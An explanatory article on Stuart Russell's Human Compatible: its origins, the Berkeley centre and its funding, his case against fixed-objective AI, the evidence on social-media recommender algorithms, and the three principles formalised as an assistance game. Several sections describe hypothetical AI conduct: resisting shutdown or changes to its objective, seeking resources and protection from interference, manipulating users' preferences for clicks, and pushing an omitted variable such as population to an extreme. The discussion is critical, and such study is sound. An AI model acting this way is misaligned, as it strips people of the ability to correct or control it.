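# Human Compatible and the three principles for provably beneficial machines

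## The book, its author and the Berkeley centre behind it

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell asks what happens if artificial intelligence (AI) research succeeds and machines come to make better decisions in the real world than people do, a question he thinks the field neglected for decades. He traces the danger to how researchers have always defined success, as a machine that achieves whatever fixed objective people give it. He proposes replacing that definition with three principles. The machine's only aim should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour.

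Viking published the book in the United States on 8 October 2019, and Allen Lane published it in Britain the same year. A Penguin paperback followed in 2020. The 2023 reissue has an afterword on developments in AI since the first edition.

### From a textbook's last section to a public warning

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, which more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries were using by the time of the reissue. The textbook is a good part of why people paid attention to *Human Compatible*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treats *Human Compatible* as important partly because its existence proved that top scientists now thought AI safety worth a book.

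Russell's account of how he got there starts with David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what follows if everyone agrees with them, and none of them has an answer ready. Russell realised that he could ask the leading figures in AI much the same question. The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, ends with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentions good and bad outcomes but reaches no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

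That November Russell tried the idea on an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He gave them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people invent faster-than-light travel, aliens visit, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked the last, because it would help people avoid the first and achieve the next two, if those are possible. On 19 April 2014 he took the argument to a far larger public in a *Huffington Post* article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, nominally a review of the film *Transcendence*.

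By the end of 2014 Russell was also proposing a remedy. On 14 November the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that talk of machines taking over the planet is a kind of religion that has attached itself to useful engineering. In one of the replies, Russell wrote that he worried about machines that are very good at making decisions but serve goals people have specified badly, not about machines becoming conscious or evil. He wanted the field to pursue intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence, and to treat this work, usually called value alignment, as part of AI in the way that containment is part of nuclear fusion research. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), published the following April, the interviewer asked him what "provably aligned" meant.

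### The centre, the two papers and the talk

The proposal still lacked its most distinctive part, the machine's uncertainty. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell later recalled that it came to him that the purpose of AI was in some sense "the aggregate quality of human experience". Nobody can write that down as an objective, so a machine that serves it would have to start out uncertain about what people want and keep learning.

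In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, expressed this mathematically in two papers. The June paper describes a game in which a person and a robot share one payoff and only the person knows what it is. The November paper reduces such a game to whether the robot will let the person switch it off. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, slides for a January 2017 workshop, Russell (2017) listed value alignment as one of several routes to good AI systems, alongside restricting what a system can do and putting constraints on a smart one. He also highlighted that in the two-player game, the robot has an incentive to ask questions first when both sides play as well as possible.

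Between the two papers, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. On 29 August 2016, the centre announced a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on the risks of advanced AI. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes the centre's focus as training systems to understand what a person really wants, whereas older methods rely on the initial programming alone. Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths joined Russell from Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan. Their possible topics included learning values from text and video, coping with human inconsistency, and trading off one person's interests against another's.

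Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes the grant as a way to build the field, because a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a respectable part of machine learning and make it easier for researchers to enter. Open Philanthropy also made the grant because of Russell himself, as it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that was already committed, though, and he thought a fully funded centre could use $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. Open Philanthropy put the chance at 50% that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably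 good reputation among its technical advisers.

Good Ventures, which funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists two later grants to the centre, a $200,000 supplement in November 2019 (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*) and a five-year renewal of $11,955,246 in January 2021 (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). With the founding grant, these total about $17.7 million.

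Russell presented the three principles to the public at the TED conference in April 2017, two and a half years before the book. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) called the first a principle of altruism and the second a law of humility. The wording differs from the book's mainly because the robot serves human "objectives" and "values" in the talk and "preferences" in the book. Russell was already uneasy with "values", and told the audience that he meant just whatever a person would prefer their life to be like, not anything high-minded.

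Russell continued to make his case after the book. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, four radio talks titled *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, on AI as an event in human history, on warfare, on the economy and on a future for humans. In spring 2022 he published *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. He argued that fixed objectives would become less and less workable as AI moved into the real world, because people cannot specify them completely and correctly.

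### What a lay reader gets

The book's ten chapters fall into three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 discuss what intelligence is, in people and in machines, and how AI might progress. Chapters 4 to 6 cover deliberate misuse of AI, machines too capable for people to control, and the debate over whether these risks deserve concern. Chapters 7 to 10 set out the new approach and its difficulties. Russell attributes the largest of these to human beings, and titles chapter 9 "Complications: Us". The proposal itself, in chapters 7 and 8, takes up only about forty of some 255 pages. Four appendices introduce search, logic, probability and machine learning.

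Unlike the research papers, which are full of symbols, the main text of the book makes its case without equations. It illustrates the problems with two characters, Harriet the human and Robbie the robot. The Science Focus article *How to make AI that works, for us* includes a scene in which Harriet comes home from work to a robot that cares about everybody's welfare equally. The scene raises the question of whether anyone would buy such a machine.

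Russell addresses his three principles to the people who design machines, and does not intend them to be programmed into a machine. They describe what a design has to achieve and leave open how. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compared them to the three laws of robotics by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The comparison misleads in one respect, because Asimov's laws are instructions built into his fictional robots, which obey them.

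Some readers agreed with the book, and a few changed their minds, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote that it had made him a convert to Russell's concerns. Others denied the danger, either because they thought superintelligent machines were impossible or very remote, or because they expected any machine that clever to have the common sense not to do harm. Russell had anticipated these objections, and when the book was published he turned one of its chapters into a magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Researchers who were already worried about AI accepted the danger but doubted the remedy. They asked whether a machine would keep deferring to people once it had learned enough about them, and whether anyone could build such a machine at all. Some philosophers and AI researchers rejected the aim itself, arguing that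 satisfying people's preferences is the wrong goal for a machine.

### The ideas the argument depends on

Almost everything in these disputes rests on a few ideas from decision theory and machine learning, none of which needs more than arithmetic.

The expected value of a gamble is its average result over many repetitions. Suppose Harriet can have a 20% chance of $10 or a 5% chance of $100. The first is worth $2 on average and the second $5, so the second looks better. The rule starts to fail with large sums. Russell points out that most people would take a certain $10 million over a 1% chance of slightly more than $1 billion, even though the expected values are almost identical. When he asked his graduate students what chance of the billion would tempt them to give up the ten million, they said about 50%. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained such choices by supposing that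 people weigh the *utility* of money, its worth to them, which grows more slowly than the amount. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a few rules of consistency behaves as if maximising expected utility. One such rule is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People can choose rationally in this sense without calculating anything, as when someone on a bicycle without brakes picks the slower of two crashes.

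A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions, and a machine with one tries to maximize its total score over time. Suppose Robbie is clearing Harriet's table. The rule gives 10 points for a clear table, takes off 1 for every minute spent, and takes off 50 for a broken plate. Carrying everything in one trip takes a minute and has a 20% chance of breaking a plate, so the expected score is 10 − 1 − 10, or −1. Two trips take two minutes and break nothing, which scores 8, so Robbie makes two trips. If whoever wrote the rule had forgotten the penalty for broken plates, one trip would score 9 and Robbie would carry everything at once.

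Adding up scores like this assumes that if Harriet ranks two futures that start with the same event, her ranking will stay the same after the event has happened. Russell grants that rationality does not require this, and that the assumption does not allow for preferences that change, as people's do.

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have led to high total rewards, without being told which actions are good. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Russell gave the example of a program that learned to play a video game to raise the score, with no built-in knowledge of aliens, bullets, left or right. He said a newborn baby that did this would seem possessed.

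Without its scoring rule, Robbie has to work out whether Harriet minds broken plates. It starts with a *prior belief*, the probability it gives each answer before seeing any evidence, which here is fifty-fifty. In this example, people choose the option that suits them better four times out of five. Robbie then sees Harriet clear the table in two trips. Of a hundred possible Harriets, fifty mind about plates and fifty don't. Forty of the first fifty would make two trips, and only ten of the second, so of the fifty who fit what Robbie saw, forty mind. The probability that Harriet minds has therefore risen from 50% to 80%, and it rises to about 94% if she does the same the next evening. Revising a probability in this way is called *updating*. If Robbie had started at zero, no number of careful trips would have changed the probability, which is why Russell wants the machine to leave some probability,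 however small, on every preference a person could logically have.

Robbie has just done a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's reward function from how they act. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from rewards to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning also differs from imitation, which Russell illustrated in his TED talk with his own habit of creeping down at night to take food from the fridge. A robot that copied him would raid the fridge too, whereas one that had inferred his motives might, Russell suggested, help him resist. The inference can go wrong, though, if the robot's list of possible explanations leaves out the true one. Perhaps Harriet makes two trips because she likes stretching her legs. If that possibility is not on Robbie's list, it will draw the wrong conclusion about plates from the two evenings it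 watched her.

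## Russell's case against machines with fixed objectives

Russell wants Robbie to infer what Harriet cares about because he thinks Harriet could never write it all down. His shortest public statement of why this matters is an essay he wrote for the New York Times in October 2019, the month the book came out. Its target is the practice of building machines to achieve fixed objectives, which he calls the *standard model* of AI. In the essay and in the book's first chapter, the argument goes roughly like this:

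1. A machine is intelligent to the extent that people can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.
2. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them.
3. In the real world, people cannot state what they want completely and correctly.
4. A more capable machine achieves the stated objective more fully, so the same mistake does more damage.
5. A capable machine also has reason to stop people from correcting the mistake, because it will fail at its objective if they switch it off or change the objective.

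Russell concludes that people need to replace the standard model before machines overtake them in the areas that matter.

The definition in step 1 comes from philosophy and economics, where acting rationally has long meant choosing actions likely to achieve one's objectives. Russell applies it to living things, and says even the bacterium *E. coli* has a little intelligence, since it swims for longer when it senses glucose increasing and so tends to reach food. The definition leaves open whether the objective is a good one. That is reasonable for people, who have objectives of their own, but Russell thinks it was a mistake to apply the definition to machines. Other fields also optimise for fixed objectives. For example, control engineers design autopilots to minimise deviations from level flight, and governments choose policies to raise GDP.

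The argument depends mostly on step 3. If people could state their objectives completely and correctly, a more capable machine would serve them better, and its resistance to interference would do little harm. Russell accepts that the standard model works in such cases, as it does on a simulated Go board. A Go program's objective leaves out nearly everything people care about, but the program can only place stones. An incomplete objective becomes dangerous when the machine can affect things the objective omits.

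Russell sees very little chance of getting the objective right outside the laboratory. He writes that a highly competent machine, combined with people's imperfect ability to specify their preferences, is all it takes "to assure catastrophe". That conclusion doesn't follow from those two conditions alone, because plenty of imperfect instructions turn out fine. He also has to show that small omissions can grow into large harms, and that people won't be able to step in when this happens.

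### King Midas and the gorillas

The story of King Midas illustrates step 3. Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold. He gets exactly what he asked for, so his food, drink and relatives turn to gold too, and he dies in misery. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point about machines in 1960, after seeing Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine, they must be certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

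*Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) describes a household version of the problem. Someone asks a robot for a high-protein dinner, there is no meat in the house, and the robot cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Russell told Conn that the kind of robot he wants would have asked Midas whether he really meant to include his food and family in his wish.

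The harm from Midas's mistake depends on whether he can reverse it. In Ovid's version, the god Bacchus lets him wash the gift off in a river. Russell notes that in stories about three wishes, the third wish is always to undo the first two. Step 5 of his argument is that a capable machine might not let people undo a mistaken objective.

Russell compares humans with gorillas to make a point about power, in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people have better tools and more cunning. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

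The comparison with gorillas works well as a warning that intelligence brings power. It is less useful for predicting what machines would do with that power, since humans evolved with needs of their own and nobody designed them to serve gorillas. Russell explains what machines would do by using the standard model, in which people give machines fixed objectives to pursue. In 1951 Alan Turing told a Manchester audience to expect machines to take control at some stage, and Russell believes Turing had in mind machines of this kind, with objectives that conflict with human benefit.

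This argument assumes that someone will build such machines, and Russell expects the rewards to be too large to resist. He imagines AI raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that people in a developed country would call respectable. That would increase world GDP almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and he puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion.

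### How a forgotten variable reaches an extreme

In his 2014 reply on Edge, Russell explained how leaving something out of a machine's objective can lead to disaster. When the objective depends on only some of the things the machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, and those may include something people care about.

Suppose Robbie vacuums Harriet's floors and must choose a speed. Each notch of speed is worth 6 points to Harriet in cleaner floors. She loses points to the noise equal to the square of the speed, so 1 at speed 1, 4 at speed 2 and 100 at speed 10. At speed *s* she gets 6*s* − *s*² points, which is highest at speed 3, where she gets 18 − 9 = 9. But whoever wrote Robbie's objective left out the noise. Robbie maximises 6*s*, which rises with every notch, so it always runs at top speed.

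| Robbie's top speed | Robbie's score | What Harriet gets | What she would get at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 60 | −40 | 9 |

The objective contains the same mistake in every row. Harriet loses 1 point to it with the weakest motor, which she might never notice, but she loses 49 with the strongest, while Robbie's score is the best in the table. This is step 4, and it also means that a weak machine's good record is poor evidence that a stronger machine with the same objective will do well.

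Leaving something out of the objective doesn't always end this way. Noise went to its maximum because more cleaning meant more noise. If the floors were spotless at speed 3 and Robbie got no reward for going faster, it would have no reason to. Harriet could include noise in the objective once she noticed the problem, but she would then have to think of what else Robbie might sacrifice for clean floors, and she would have more to anticipate as Robbie became more capable.

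In a much grimmer example from the New York Times essay, people tell a superintelligent climate-control system to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels, and it decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. The forgotten variable is the number of people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019) that such worries rest on flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence.

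### Why a machine might resist correction

Step 5 depends on *instrumental goals*, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any final goal. Money is a human example, since it would help both a person who wants better healthcare and one who wants to travel. Transpolitica lists equivalents for a machine, including gaining memory and processing power, being protected from interference, staying switched on, and keeping its objectives unchanged.

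Less intuitively, a machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist changes to that objective. Suppose Robbie's objective counts only clean floors, and Harriet plans to make it count noise as well from tomorrow. Robbie judges this change by the objective it has today, so the change is a loss, because tomorrow it would vacuum at speed 3 and leave more dirt behind. Robbie may understand perfectly well why Harriet wants the change, but her reasons don't affect its score.

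Russell argues that a machine doesn't need a fear of death to preserve itself, because self-preservation will appear as a subgoal of whatever objective people give it. He is arguing against the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who sees no reason for machines to have a survival instinct unless people build one in. Faced with a machine that protects itself, Russell thinks, people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

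"Whatever objective" is too broad. A thermostat has an objective, but it can't foresee being unplugged. The argument applies only to machines that can foresee an interruption and have some way to prevent it. The machine's objective must also reach far enough into the future for the interruption to matter, and preventing the interruption must help the objective more than it hinders it. Russell is thinking of machines that plan well over long periods in the real world, and for those the conditions are plausible. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems would meet them.

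### Have social-media algorithms already made the mistake?

Russell's main present-day example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. According to Russell, companies typically design them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He says the way to do this is to change users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict, rather than simply to learn what each user likes. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making users more extreme raises click-through. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

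Whether an algorithm would do this depends on how many future clicks it counts. Suppose Harriet clicks on 30% of ordinary news items and 20% of angry political ones, but after seeing twenty angry items she would click on 50% of them. Over a hundred items, ordinary news gets 30 clicks. Angry politics gets 4 from the first twenty and 40 from the remaining eighty, or 44 in all. An algorithm that maximises total clicks will choose the angry items if it detects this pattern. One that maximises only the next click will never start showing them, because 20% is less than 30%.

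A short-sighted algorithm could still make Harriet angrier if she already clicked on angry items most. That would be a side effect, since the algorithm would show her the same items even if her views never changed. Russell's claim is stronger because, in his account, the change in the user produces the extra clicks.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, doubted in 2020 that the algorithms were radicalising people at all. He cited a study in which social-media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and recent studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and may have done the opposite. He cautioned that some of this evidence was only correlational, and that he had heard YouTube's older algorithms, which the studies did not cover, were much worse.

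Simulations give Russell's mechanism some support. In work described by CITRIS, a University of California research institute, the Berkeley doctoral student Micah Carroll, with Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, found that certain recommender systems learn to manipulate users' preferences. They also proposed a way to choose algorithms that keep those preferences closer to how they would have developed naturally. A learning algorithm can therefore find the strategy Russell describes, but simulated users change their minds according to rules set by researchers, and real people may be harder to influence.

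Experiments on real people have had mixed results. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed a randomly chosen group the newest posts first instead of the usual feed. These people spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes or hostility towards the other party.

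In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy, at least in the short term.

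In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes shifted their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

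Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made some of their opinions more conservative, such as those on the war in Ukraine. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers explain this by saying that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. If so, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, like the one on Facebook and Instagram, could miss a change that had already happened.

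These results support a much weaker claim than Russell's, that a feed can shift some political opinions a little within weeks. The experiments were not designed to test whether users became more predictable, the central claim in his account. They also could not measure the effects of such feeds on a whole society over years, so they don't rule out the large political consequences he lists. For now those consequences are conjecture, and he states them with far more confidence than the evidence justifies.

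The example is more convincing as a case of a badly chosen objective, because clicks can be a poor guide to what users want even when nobody's preferences change. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model in which a user's impulsive self makes choices that their reflective self later regrets. In this model, an algorithm that maximises engagement can leave users worse off, depending on the type of content. None of this depends on step 5. Companies can change these algorithms whenever they like, and if they are slow to do so, the reason is more likely to be the revenue from clicks than resistance from the software.

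## The three principles and the game that formalises them

Clicks make a bad objective, but Russell doesn't want companies to go looking for a perfect one. He wants designers to stop giving machines finished objectives at all. In chapter 7 of the book, Russell proposes three principles instead:

- On the machine's purpose: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."
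- On what it knows at the start: "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are."
- On how it finds out: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

Russell uses "preferences" broadly. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in detail a life they might lead. Anyone who could say which life they would rather have, or that they don't mind which, has a preference in his sense, no matter how far in the future the lives differ.

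The principles describe in plain words a shared-payoff game that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already defined. The game's results also depend on several assumptions that the principles don't mention.

### A machine with no aims of its own

The first principle makes the machine purely altruistic, so it gives no weight to its own wellbeing or survival. Robbie may still look after himself, but only because Harriet would lose his help and have to pay for repairs if he broke. Russell warns that a separate wish to survive would give Robbie an incentive that doesn't quite match her interests.

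Robbie also shouldn't adopt Harriet's wants as his own. If he watches her every morning, he should learn that she wants coffee without starting to want it himself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by giving both players the same reward function, Harriet's. Robbie's aim never changes, but he gets better at pursuing it as he learns what her reward function is.

Russell proposes a separate model of each person's preferences under this principle, though people often misread it as a plan to install one set of values in every machine. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels had argued that people will never agree on one conception of the good life. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell replied that nobody he knew of in alignment research expected to put a single universal set of values into a machine. Russell's approach would need billions of models, and he points out that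 Facebook was already maintaining more than two billion individual profiles. The basic game has only one person, so it leaves open how a machine should weigh different people's preferences against each other.

People can also have preferences about whether to accept help. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell said that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do at some point, because people don't want to lose their abilities in the long run. But someone who wants their laces tied now may also want to stay capable, and the principle doesn't specify how Robbie should work out which wish should take priority.

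### Why uncertainty isn't enough by itself

A machine that is uncertain of its objective treats Harriet's shout of "stop" as evidence that it has got something wrong, while a machine that is certain learns nothing from the shout about what to do. Russell expects the uncertain machine to ask permission, try things out on a small scale first, and let Harriet switch it off. He told 80,000 Hours that the second principle is just a statement of fact, and that it is the part that makes the new model safe.

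AI researchers had accepted since the 1980s that machines would be unsure about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but they nearly always still assumed that the objective was known perfectly. Russell calls this a "huge blind spot".

However, uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more, so the second principle needs the third. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later paper that shares the book's subtitle, Russell notes that a machine which can't get more evidence can average over the possible objectives and pursue the average. It then behaves just like a machine with a fixed objective. Suppose Robbie thinks a paperclip could be worth anything from nothing to $1 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. If he can never learn more, he will act as though it were worth 50¢.

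### Behaviour as evidence

The third principle ties the meaning of "preferences" to something a machine can observe. Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say a preference exists if it could never affect any choice, real or hypothetical. The principle also makes the machine useful, because a robot that knew nothing about what people want couldn't help them.

Russell uses "behaviour" broadly, to include not only what a household robot sees through its camera but also books, films, and even Sumerian records of copper traded for barley, which reveal a little about what people cared about. The way people arrange their homes is also evidence of their preferences. For example, they put vases in the middle of the table because they don't want them to fall and break.

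A machine that infers people's motives instead of copying their behaviour can learn even from bad behaviour. Russell imagines an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine that watched him should conclude that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for a way to help that doesn't make others worse off. To reach that conclusion, the machine needs a good account of why people do what they do, which is hard to get because people often act against their own interests.

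### How the principles differ from Asimov's laws

A review published by AI and Faith also likens the principles to Asimov's laws. Russell says in a note that the parallel is "entirely coincidental". Both sets have three rules but otherwise have little in common.

Asimov's first law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Russell considers the third law unnecessary because self-preservation helps with almost any goal, including serving people.

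Asimov's first law puts preventing harm above everything else. If Harriet wants to go rock climbing, a robot that follows the law literally has to stop her. Robbie would give the danger as much weight as Harriet does, and might help her climb.

A robot that follows the three principles also treats an order as information about what a person wants and believes. In one of Russell's examples, Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends Robbie for coffee. The station has none, and the nearest cup is two hundred miles away. A robot that treated the order as a goal would fetch that cup and return ten days later with the coffee dried up. Robbie infers from the order that Harriet wants coffee and believes there is some nearby at a reasonable price. Since she is wrong about that, he can go back and tell her.

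The drawback of Robbie's flexibility is that Russell's principles contain no ban on harm that might restrain a robot that had badly misread Harriet. Russell doesn't think a ban would help much, because he expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to get around prohibitions as people get around tax law.

### The assistance game

Russell calls such a game an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's lead author, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the main benefit of these games is to let researchers think about AI without assuming an obvious, measurable goal. The progress report by CHAI (2020), the Berkeley centre, presents the assistance game as one way to formalise the new model, so the principles don't depend on it.

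Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. Their example, in which the two players make office supplies, shows what each symbol stands for.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples Harriet has, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | What the human can do | Make 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples |
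| Aᴿ | What the robot can do | Make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Harriet's items count in the first round and Robbie's in the second |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, a hidden parameter | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
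| P₀ | The prior over starting states and θ | Every value of θ is equally likely |
| γ | How much later rewards count | 1, so both rounds count in full |

At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ. Both players know the prior, but only Harriet sees θ. At each step they look at the state, choose their actions, and see what the other has done. Both then receive the same reward. Robbie can base his choices only on past states and actions, so he can't work out θ from his rewards.

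Nothing in R rewards teaching or learning. Harriet still has a reason to teach, because Robbie will soon act on his beliefs about her, and she will be worse off if they are wrong. Robbie has a reason to learn because he loses exactly what she loses. An employer can't count on the same from an employee, who has separate interests and may prefer to keep the employer uninformed. Robbie has no separate interests, so all the problems in the assistance game come from what he doesn't know.

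Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't account for teaching, because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Russell gives the example of a robot learning surgery. A surgeon with a student beside her explains what she is doing, points out mistakes to avoid, and describes what she would do if something went wrong. A surgeon working alone would have no reason to do any of this, so a robot that assumes she is alone can't interpret it.

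### Turning two players into one planner

Games in which two partners each know something the other doesn't are usually very hard to solve. Each partner has to think about what the other has seen and what the other thinks they have seen, and the possibilities multiply with every step. General methods for solving these games take time that grows doubly exponentially.

The assistance game is easier because only θ is hidden, and it never changes. To use this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives Robbie an action and gives Harriet a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.4". Harriet looks at θ and follows the rule. The coordinator sees what she makes and updates the probabilities it assigns to values of θ.

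The problem now has a single decision-maker who can't see part of the situation. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which researchers already have methods for solving. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. Because the problem is a POMDP, the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and Robbie's current beliefs about θ, not on how he came to hold them.

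The coordinator is imaginary, though. The solution is the best that Harriet and Robbie could do if they agreed on their strategies before Harriet learned θ. The researchers acknowledge that real people and robots can't be programmed to follow one agreed plan.

### Paperclips and staples

Russell uses the same office-supplies game in the book, with the same choices and prior, but gives the values in money. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple 1 − θ dollars. If a paperclip is worth 45¢ to her and a staple 55¢, she would make two staples when working alone, worth $1.10, because one of each would be worth only $1.00.

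Harriet's best choice when Robbie is watching depends on how he will interpret it, and how he should interpret it depends on how she chooses. Russell resolves this circularity by starting with a simple strategy for Harriet, finding Robbie's best response, then finding Harriet's best response to that, and repeating until neither strategy changes.

If Harriet just makes what she likes best and Robbie sees her make two staples, he concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so a staple is worth 75¢ on average, and his best choice is 90 staples, worth $67.50. By the same reasoning, he answers two paperclips with 90 paperclips. Harriet would make one of each only if she valued them equally, in which case Robbie's best choice is 50 of each.

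Now Harriet can take Robbie's replies into account. If she makes two staples, he makes 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. The two choices are equally good when 1 − θ = 51/92, so when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Below that value, she should make two staples. By symmetry, she should make two paperclips when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, she should make one of each.

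Robbie's replies stay the same. When he sees one of each, he now concludes that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and 50 of each is still his best choice. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

If Harriet values paperclips at 45¢, she is inside the middle range. She gives up 10¢ of her own production by making one of each. Robbie then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00 to her, instead of 90 staples worth $49.50, so she comes out 40¢ ahead overall.

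Averaging over all values of θ shows how much each part of the arrangement is worth:

| How they play | Average value to Harriet |
|---|---|
| Robbie learns nothing and makes 50 of each | $51.50 |
| Harriet makes what she likes best and Robbie learns from it | $69.00 |
| Harriet also takes Robbie's learning into account | $69.27 |
| Robbie knows θ from the start | $69.28 |

Nearly all the gain comes from Robbie paying attention to what Harriet would have done anyway. Her teaching adds only 27¢, although that brings them within a cent of what they could achieve if he knew θ. Russell slightly overstates this when he writes that Robbie acts just as he would if he knew her preferences exactly. If Robbie knew θ, he would make 50 of each when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. That range is slightly wider than the one Harriet signals, so knowing θ would change what he does in about one game in 400.

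Russell also writes, wrongly, that the game has only one equilibrium. Suppose Harriet makes two paperclips to tell Robbie that she wants staples, and two staples to tell him that she wants paperclips. If Robbie understands this backwards code, neither gains by abandoning it alone. The code is worth $68.28 on average, a little less than the natural code, because the two items Harriet makes are the kind she doesn't want.

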